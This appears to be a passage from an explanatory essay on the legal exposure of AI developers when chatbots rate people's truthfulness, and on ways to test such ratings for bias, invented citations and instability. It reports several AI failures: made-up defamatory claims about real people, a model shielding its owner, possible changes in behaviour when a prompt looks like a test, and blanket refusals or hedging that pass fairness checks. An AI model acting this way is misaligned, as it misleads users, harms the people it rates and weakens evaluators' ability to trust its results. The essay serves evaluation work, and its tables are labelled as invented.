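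If the rating of the brother-in-law is based only on text messages the user pasted in, the developer can argue that it is an opinion about facts the user already has. The developer can't make that argument if the model searched the web and found someone else with his name. One of the earlier suits, *Battle v. Microsoft*, was about AI output that merged documents on two people with similar names.

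The third and fourth answers are in this order because the reasoned rating, though much more useful, makes factual claims that the senator could disprove, such as "has repeated some after being corrected" and "lower than most senators". The 23 resembles Avvo's scores for lawyers, but it would also become a factual claim if the developer explained that it was the percentage of the senator's checked claims that were true. Accurate reasons presented with their evidence still help the developer more than a bare number does, so developers shouldn't rely on vagueness to stay safe.

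A developer can still be liable for repeating a defamatory ruling even if the record attributes it to PolitiFact. Most states protect fair reports of court rulings and other official proceedings, and a few also protect neutral reports of newsworthy accusations. PolitiFact isn't an official body, so the developer would often have to argue that the ruling is true or is protected opinion. If the record says PolitiFact gave the senator nine bad rulings and the correct number is eight, US courts usually wouldn't treat that as a falsehood, because the gist is still right.

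### England and Germany

In England the defendant has to prove that a defamatory statement of fact was true, whereas a US senator suing for defamation has to prove that it was false. England also has no actual-malice rule for politicians. Under the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. An answer read by one skeptical user would probably not cause serious harm, but the same answer given to half the people in a constituency might.

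The Act also has a defense of honest opinion, which could reverse part of the ranking. The statement has to indicate, at least in general terms, what the opinion is based on. "I'd give the senator 4 out of 10, because of these budget figures" can meet that condition, while "23 out of 100" on its own probably can't. The defense also fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. English courts have yet to decide how this applies to a company whose staff have formed no opinion of the senator. An English judgment may be hard to collect in the United States, because a 2010 federal law stops US courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards.

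A court in Munich has ruled against Google over AI Overviews. Users who searched for a publisher's name with the word "scam" saw an answer saying that the company was "known for dubious business practices", followed by a list of features of the supposed fraud. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the system had confused two publishers with other companies. The wording is close to a rating of a person, though the subjects were businesses.

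Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle, reports that the judges rejected both arguments and called the Overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content". After the publishers sent a formal legal warning, a search on February 10, 2026, still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80 percent of the costs. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling wasn't final.

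### Accuracy under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can complain without showing damage to their reputation, so the rule also covers harmless mistakes.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against ChatGPT twice. Its 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block the information but not correct it. The 2025 complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private person in Norway. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real hometown and the correct number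 of children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after a later version began searching the web, but noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model and that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse breaking the accuracy rule.

Those are noyb's arguments rather than settled law. The EU's Court of Justice has established that opinions about a person can be that person's data, holding in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments are partly the candidate's data. It is less clear what would make a rating inaccurate. The senator could reasonably demand that a developer remove an invented PolitiFact ruling or correct a count from nine to eight. A demand to change a 4 to a 7 is harder to justify, since *Nowak* didn't give candidates a right to better marks.

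EU countries have to balance data protection with freedom of expression, and the Court interprets "journalism" broadly enough to include people who don't work for the press. A developer could argue that reporting a senator's record is journalism, but would have a hard time arguing the same about the brother-in-law's text messages. The user who pasted them in may be exempt, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but the exemption doesn't automatically cover a company that provides the tool.

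### Scores that other people act on

The most important case for numerical ratings was brought by a German woman after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given the bank a score for her. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision.

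In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, since the agency didn't refuse the loan and the lender didn't calculate the score. Such decisions are lawful only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the Court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

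The SCHUFA ruling is settled law for credit scores used in this way. Whether it extends to truthfulness ratings is open to argument, but the argument is strong in some cases. If an insurer routinely rejects claims from people whom a model scores below 30 for honesty, the situation is almost the same as in SCHUFA. But a voter who reads that Senator X scores 23 and votes for someone else isn't making a decision with a legal effect on the senator.

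The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, to companies as well as governments. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behavior or personal characteristics, and a truthfulness rating built from years of statements could fit that description. But the Act bans such a system only if its scores lead to bad treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior.

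A warning to double-check a senator's budget figures, based on the senator's past budget figures, almost certainly doesn't meet that second part, because the context is the same and looking up a number is hardly disproportionate treatment. The risk is much higher for a company that scores private people's honesty from their social media posts and sells the results to landlords. Someone could lose an apartment for repeating a false rumor about a football player, which is trivial and unrelated to renting. The developer couldn't safely blame the landlord, because the European Commission's guidelines account for cases where one organization produces the score and another uses it. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but for a large company the fine for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

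## How to test a model's assessments of people

A tester can't mark a model's answer to "How truthful is Senator X, out of 10?" wrong, as they could with arithmetic, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. The question mixes accuracy with intent, no full list of the senator's statements exists, and fact-checkers' totals depend on which statements they chose to check.

Testers can find some faults in a model's assessment of a senator without knowing how truthful the senator is. The model may invent a fact-check, change its rating from 4 to 7 when the user rewords the question, or discuss one party's senators but decline to discuss the other's. A model could avoid all these faults and still be wrong about every senator. Only comparing its assessments with claims the senators make later comes close to measuring whether the assessments are right.

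### Opening every source

Citations are the easiest part to check. The tester picks perhaps 100 people, some famous, some with one or two fact-checks and some with none, and asks the model for each person's fact-check record with sources. Someone then opens every source and checks that the article exists, that it concerns this person rather than a namesake, and that the ruling and the count match what the model reported. Invented and misreported rulings need separate totals, because changing "Half True" to "false" is a different problem from making up an article.

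The people with no fact-checks are especially useful for testing whether a model invents rulings, because the correct answer about them is that there is nothing to report.

A clean result means less than it seems to. If a tester checks 300 citations and finds none invented, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number checked gives a good approximation of the upper limit.)

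This test also doesn't detect what the model left out. If the developer has published a fixed list of sources, the tester can search them for everything about each person and count the favorable and unfavorable details the model omitted.

### Declines in 200 pairs

To test whether a model declines to assess politicians equally often across parties, a tester could assemble 200 pairs, each with one Democrat and one Republican who hold similar offices and have similar records. The tester asks the model the same question about all 400 politicians, using a new chat for each. The tester has to define a decline beforehand, for example as an answer with no rating and no finding about the person. Two people then use that definition to sort the answers, with the politicians' names removed.

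Here is an invented result:

| | Answers about the Republican | Declines about the Republican | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers about the Democrat** | 116 | 14 | 130 |
| **Declines about the Democrat** | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The model declined for 35 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 44 pairs in which it treated the two politicians differently. The 95 percent margin of error for paired data is:

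margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is 30, c is 14 and n is 200, so the margin is 1.96 × √42.72 / 200, or 6.4 points. The true gap is probably between 1.6 and 14.4 points. That is decent evidence that the model declines more often about these Democrats, but the gap could be trivial or serious. A tester who treated the politicians as two separate groups instead of as pairs would get a margin of 9.0 points and couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

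Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 910 pairs, if the model kept splitting them at the same rate. Congress has only 535 members, so the tester would need state legislators and candidates too. Asking about the same 200 pairs ten times would average out the model's randomness but wouldn't add any politicians to the sample.

### A false finding of bias

Now suppose the tester had matched the politicians only by office. The model ignores party completely. It declines 60 percent of the time when a politician has fewer than five published fact-checks, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. In this sample, more of the Democrats happen to have thin records:

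| | Democrats | Declines | Republicans | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five fact-checks | 100 | 60 | 68 | 41 |
| Five or more | 100 | 10 | 132 | 13 |
| **Total** | **200** | **70** | **200** | **54** |

The totals are again 70 and 54. The tester would report that the model protects Democrats, when it was only responding to the amount of evidence. Splitting the results by the size of the record reveals the mistake, because within each row the model declines at the same rate for both parties. Such an imbalance in the records could easily occur, since by NewsBusters' count PolitiFact ruled on far more statements by Republican officials than by Democratic ones in early 2026.

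Bad matching can also hide a real bias. Testers should match people on the number of checks, how old the checks are, what subjects they cover and what share went against the person. They should publish the list of pairs so that others can object to them.

Comparing real politicians with closely matched fact-checking records can show whether a model adds bias to those records, but not whether the records were already biased. If PolitiFact is harsher on Republicans, a Republican with the same record as a Democrat is actually more accurate, and a model that rates them equally reproduces that bias.

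Invented politicians can be matched exactly, because the tester writes one record of 20 claims, with the evidence for each, and changes only the party. The tester can also change an irrelevant detail, such as a favorite color, to get a baseline for random variation, as the experiment on posters' jobs did. But tests with invented politicians can't show what a model has learned about real ones, so it makes sense to run tests with both.

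### Comparing what the answers contain

A model that declines equally often for both sides can still write harsher answers about one of them. To test for this, the tester removes names and parties from each pair of answers, and graders record each answer's rating, number of specific findings, sources, caveats and any accusation of lying. The tester then compares the two answers in each pair.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and had models argue for and against each one. They used two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is how evenly a model's rhetoric treats the two subjects, judged against a list of 38 manipulation techniques. *Helpfulness consistency* is how directly and fully the model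 follows the prompts.

Of the existing models that Phan and colleagues compared, Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 47.4 percent for sentiment and 87.6 percent for helpfulness. The newer Grok 4.3 scored 25.2 and 71.5 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 and 76.3 percent, though it was also the grader. Phan and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order with other graders.

They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to do better on both, using another model to score its answers. On prompts about framing, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but evasive answer received little reward. Qwen's sentiment score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, which put it ahead of every other model they tried.

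That is an impressive gain from about 1,000 prompts, but applying the method to truthfulness would be risky. The training gives the highest reward to answers halfway between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. This makes sense for a question about gun control, but the halfway answer could be wrong if the question is whether a senator with forty documented falsehoods is honest. If a second senator has only two, rewarding similar answers about both would train the model to rate them alike instead of judging them by the same standard. Anyone who uses consistency training for ratings of people has to pair people with similar records first.

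### Asking again

To test for stability, the tester asks about the same person in several ways. "Is Senator X honest?", "Can I believe Senator X?" and "Does Senator X lie a lot?" should produce the same findings and about the same rating. The tester also repeats each wording perhaps ten times in new chats, because otherwise ordinary randomness looks like sensitivity to wording.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models on 24 disputed political issues, rewording the questions, adding arguments and changing the language. A model's position stayed the same across these changes in 118 of 216 cases, or 55 percent. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Changing the language had the most influence, and models tended to favor the side whose language the prompt used. A test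 of ratings should therefore ask about a Turkish politician, for example, in both Turkish and Greek.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used real posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. The study asked each model for its view of a post in seven ways and dropped the cases where the answers conflicted. That was sensible because the aim was to find out what a model consistently supports. A test of person ratings should count those cases, because there the conflicting answers are the failures. The study also measured agreement with politicians' positions, which is different from finding the politicians truthful.

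The most detailed evidence on repeated testing comes from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev had five chatbot setups from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score 40 actions by the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations on their long-term effect on the US population, using a scale from −5 to +5.

The answers were quite stable. Two setups gave the same action scores with opposite signs on the same day in only 4.3 percent of comparisons. Repeating an identical prompt changed Claude's and Gemini's scores by 0.27 to 0.39 points and Mistral's by 0.55. Scores from different setups mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second.

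People will call that ranking bias or a finding depending on whether they like it. The study can't settle which it is, because it measured whether the chatbots agree, and they may agree because they learned from much the same text. Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the actions that it and the other chatbots then scored. None of the scores concerned whether a president told the truth.

The study is more useful as a warning to testers. Scores moved by another 0.08 to 0.20 points from one day to the next, most likely because the actions were listed in a new order. Vasilyev also identified three changes in the services that users would barely have noticed. For example, on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answered much more neutrally. A tester who asked about all the Democrats that week and all the Republicans the next could have mistaken the change for party bias.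 It's safer to question both members of a pair at about the same time, in separate chats and in random order.

### Waiting for new claims

A model with a sound view of a senator's reliability should be able to predict how often the senator's later claims will be accurate. The tester asks the model for a probability, such as the chance that the senator's next checkable budget claim will be accurate, and records the answer. Over the following months, the tester draws a random sample of new claims, and people who haven't seen the predictions check them. The model must not be able to search for the answers.

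Suppose the tester collects 450 claims by many politicians:

| Model's stated probability | Claims | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 172 (86%) |
| 70% | 150 | 93 (62%) |
| 50% | 100 | 52 (52%) |

This model is somewhat overconfident, since about 180 of the 200 claims it rated at 90 percent should have been accurate, and fewer were. Its ratings still contain some information about who is reliable, because its Brier score of 0.190 is better than the 0.208 it would get by giving every claim the overall rate of 70 percent. This comparison is necessary because a model that gave everybody 70 percent would match the overall results almost perfectly while giving users no information about any particular politician.

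The tester should also separate the results by party. If claims that the model gives a 70 percent chance of being accurate prove accurate 80 percent of the time for one party and 60 percent for the other, the model underrates the first party and overrates the second. This is better evidence of bias than a comparison of matched pairs, because it doesn't depend on anyone's old rulings. It still depends on the people who check the new claims, so the tester should hide the speaker's name from them where possible.

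The drawback is the wait. A developer may have replaced the model before the results are in.

### The developer's own executives

A company has a handful of well-known executives, too few for statistics like those for the 200 pairs. Comparing several companies' models helps. In this invented example, each model rates two chief executives out of 10, averaged over many repeats:

| | Company A's chief | Company B's chief |
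|---|---|---|
| A's model | 7 | 5 |
| B's model | 5 | 6 |
| Average of three other companies' models | 5 | 5 |

A's model rates A's chief two points higher than the outside models do, and B's model rates B's chief one point higher. Either company could reply that its model has more information about its chief. The tester can check this by reading the answers. If A's model leaves out a documented false statement that the other models mention, having more information is a poor explanation for its higher rating.

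The list of people for the model to assess should include its maker's major investors, and also its maker's critics and rivals, since a model could favor its maker by being unfair to critics and rivals. The tester needs to use the public product, with search on, because the developer's system prompt and choice of sources affect the answer. The tester also has to repeat the test after every update. A single line added to Grok's prompt was enough to shield its owner, and an audit from the month before would have missed it.

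### What developers measure now

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
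- covering one side more fully
- refusing without a good reason

The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. Overall, the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is little help in judging the political ones. The evaluation left out web search, which a chatbot needs to keep up with fact-checkers' findings.

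*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model grades whether both answers are equally helpful, whether they mention opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. In the November 2025 comparison of six models, four scored between 94 and 97 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 percent, and Llama 4 scored 66 percent.

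Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 percent of requests, down from 5.1 percent. Part of the improvement came from treating requests for funny political stories more evenly. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic reported 99 percent in October for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

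The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, couldn't find how many pairs were used for the official score of 99 percent or which grader scored them. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. Even 36 out of 36 would be consistent with a true pass rate of 90 percent, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the official score.

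Scores this close to 100 leave little room to tell good models apart, and they may not carry over to questions about people. The published descriptions of these evaluations differ in how near they come to asking a model to rate somebody:

| Evaluation | What it measures | Requests to rate a named person's truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bias in answers on policy and culture | None among the published examples |
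| Anthropic | Equal help for opposing positions | None among the published examples |
| Phan and colleagues | Even rhetoric and help across paired subjects | Includes named politicians, but asks for arguments for and against them |
| Vasilyev | Stability of scores for presidents' actions | No, rates the actions |

Anthropic publishes its prompts and grading instructions, so adding such requests to its pairs would be fairly easy. Matching the politicians' records would be hard.

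### How a model can pass and still be unfair

The tester's politics can affect the result. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but became moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the strongest effect. A user who asks "Why does that crook Senator X keep lying?" may therefore get a different assessment than a tester who politely asks whether the senator is honest. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also infer the tester's views from them.

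To remedy this, the tester sets up accounts with left-leaning, right-leaning and nonpolitical histories, asks the model the same questions about the same people from each account, and compares the findings and ratings. OpenAI's standard works well here. The model may mirror a user's tone, but its facts, coverage and reasoning should stay the same.

Prompts should also resemble what people ask, in case a model behaves differently when a question looks like a test. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Tests that cover only presidents and senators would miss the little-known candidates for whom a chatbot's opinion might matter most.

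Two answers can be equally polite but differ in substance. One might list four false statements by a senator, with dates, while the other says only that a different senator "has faced scrutiny". Automated graders can miss this. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked. Counting the specific findings in each answer, separately from any score for tone, shows the difference. People should also read a sample of the pairs, though in a similar exercise by Anthropic, human graders agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

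A model that refuses every question about a person would pass tests for partisan bias, false citations, inconsistent answers and favoritism toward its maker. Phan and colleagues found the same problem in training, where rewarding balance alone pushed a model toward hedging and refusal. Testers can also accidentally leave refusals out of their results. When a chatbot refused to score the presidential actions, Vasilyev ran the prompt again in a new chat, so the published scores don't show how often chatbots refused.

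Testers should report the model's overall rate of declines with every result. They can also include people about whom a good answer clearly exists, such as a senator with 200 published fact-checks, and count a decline as a failure. If the developer's policy is to check only claims, it is fairer to test whether the model offers to check the senator's claims and does it well. The test should also include some private people whom the model should decline to rate, such as a brother-in-law known only from a few text messages. A model that declines to rate him but gives a sourced record for the senator is responding to the difference in evidence rather than declining every time.
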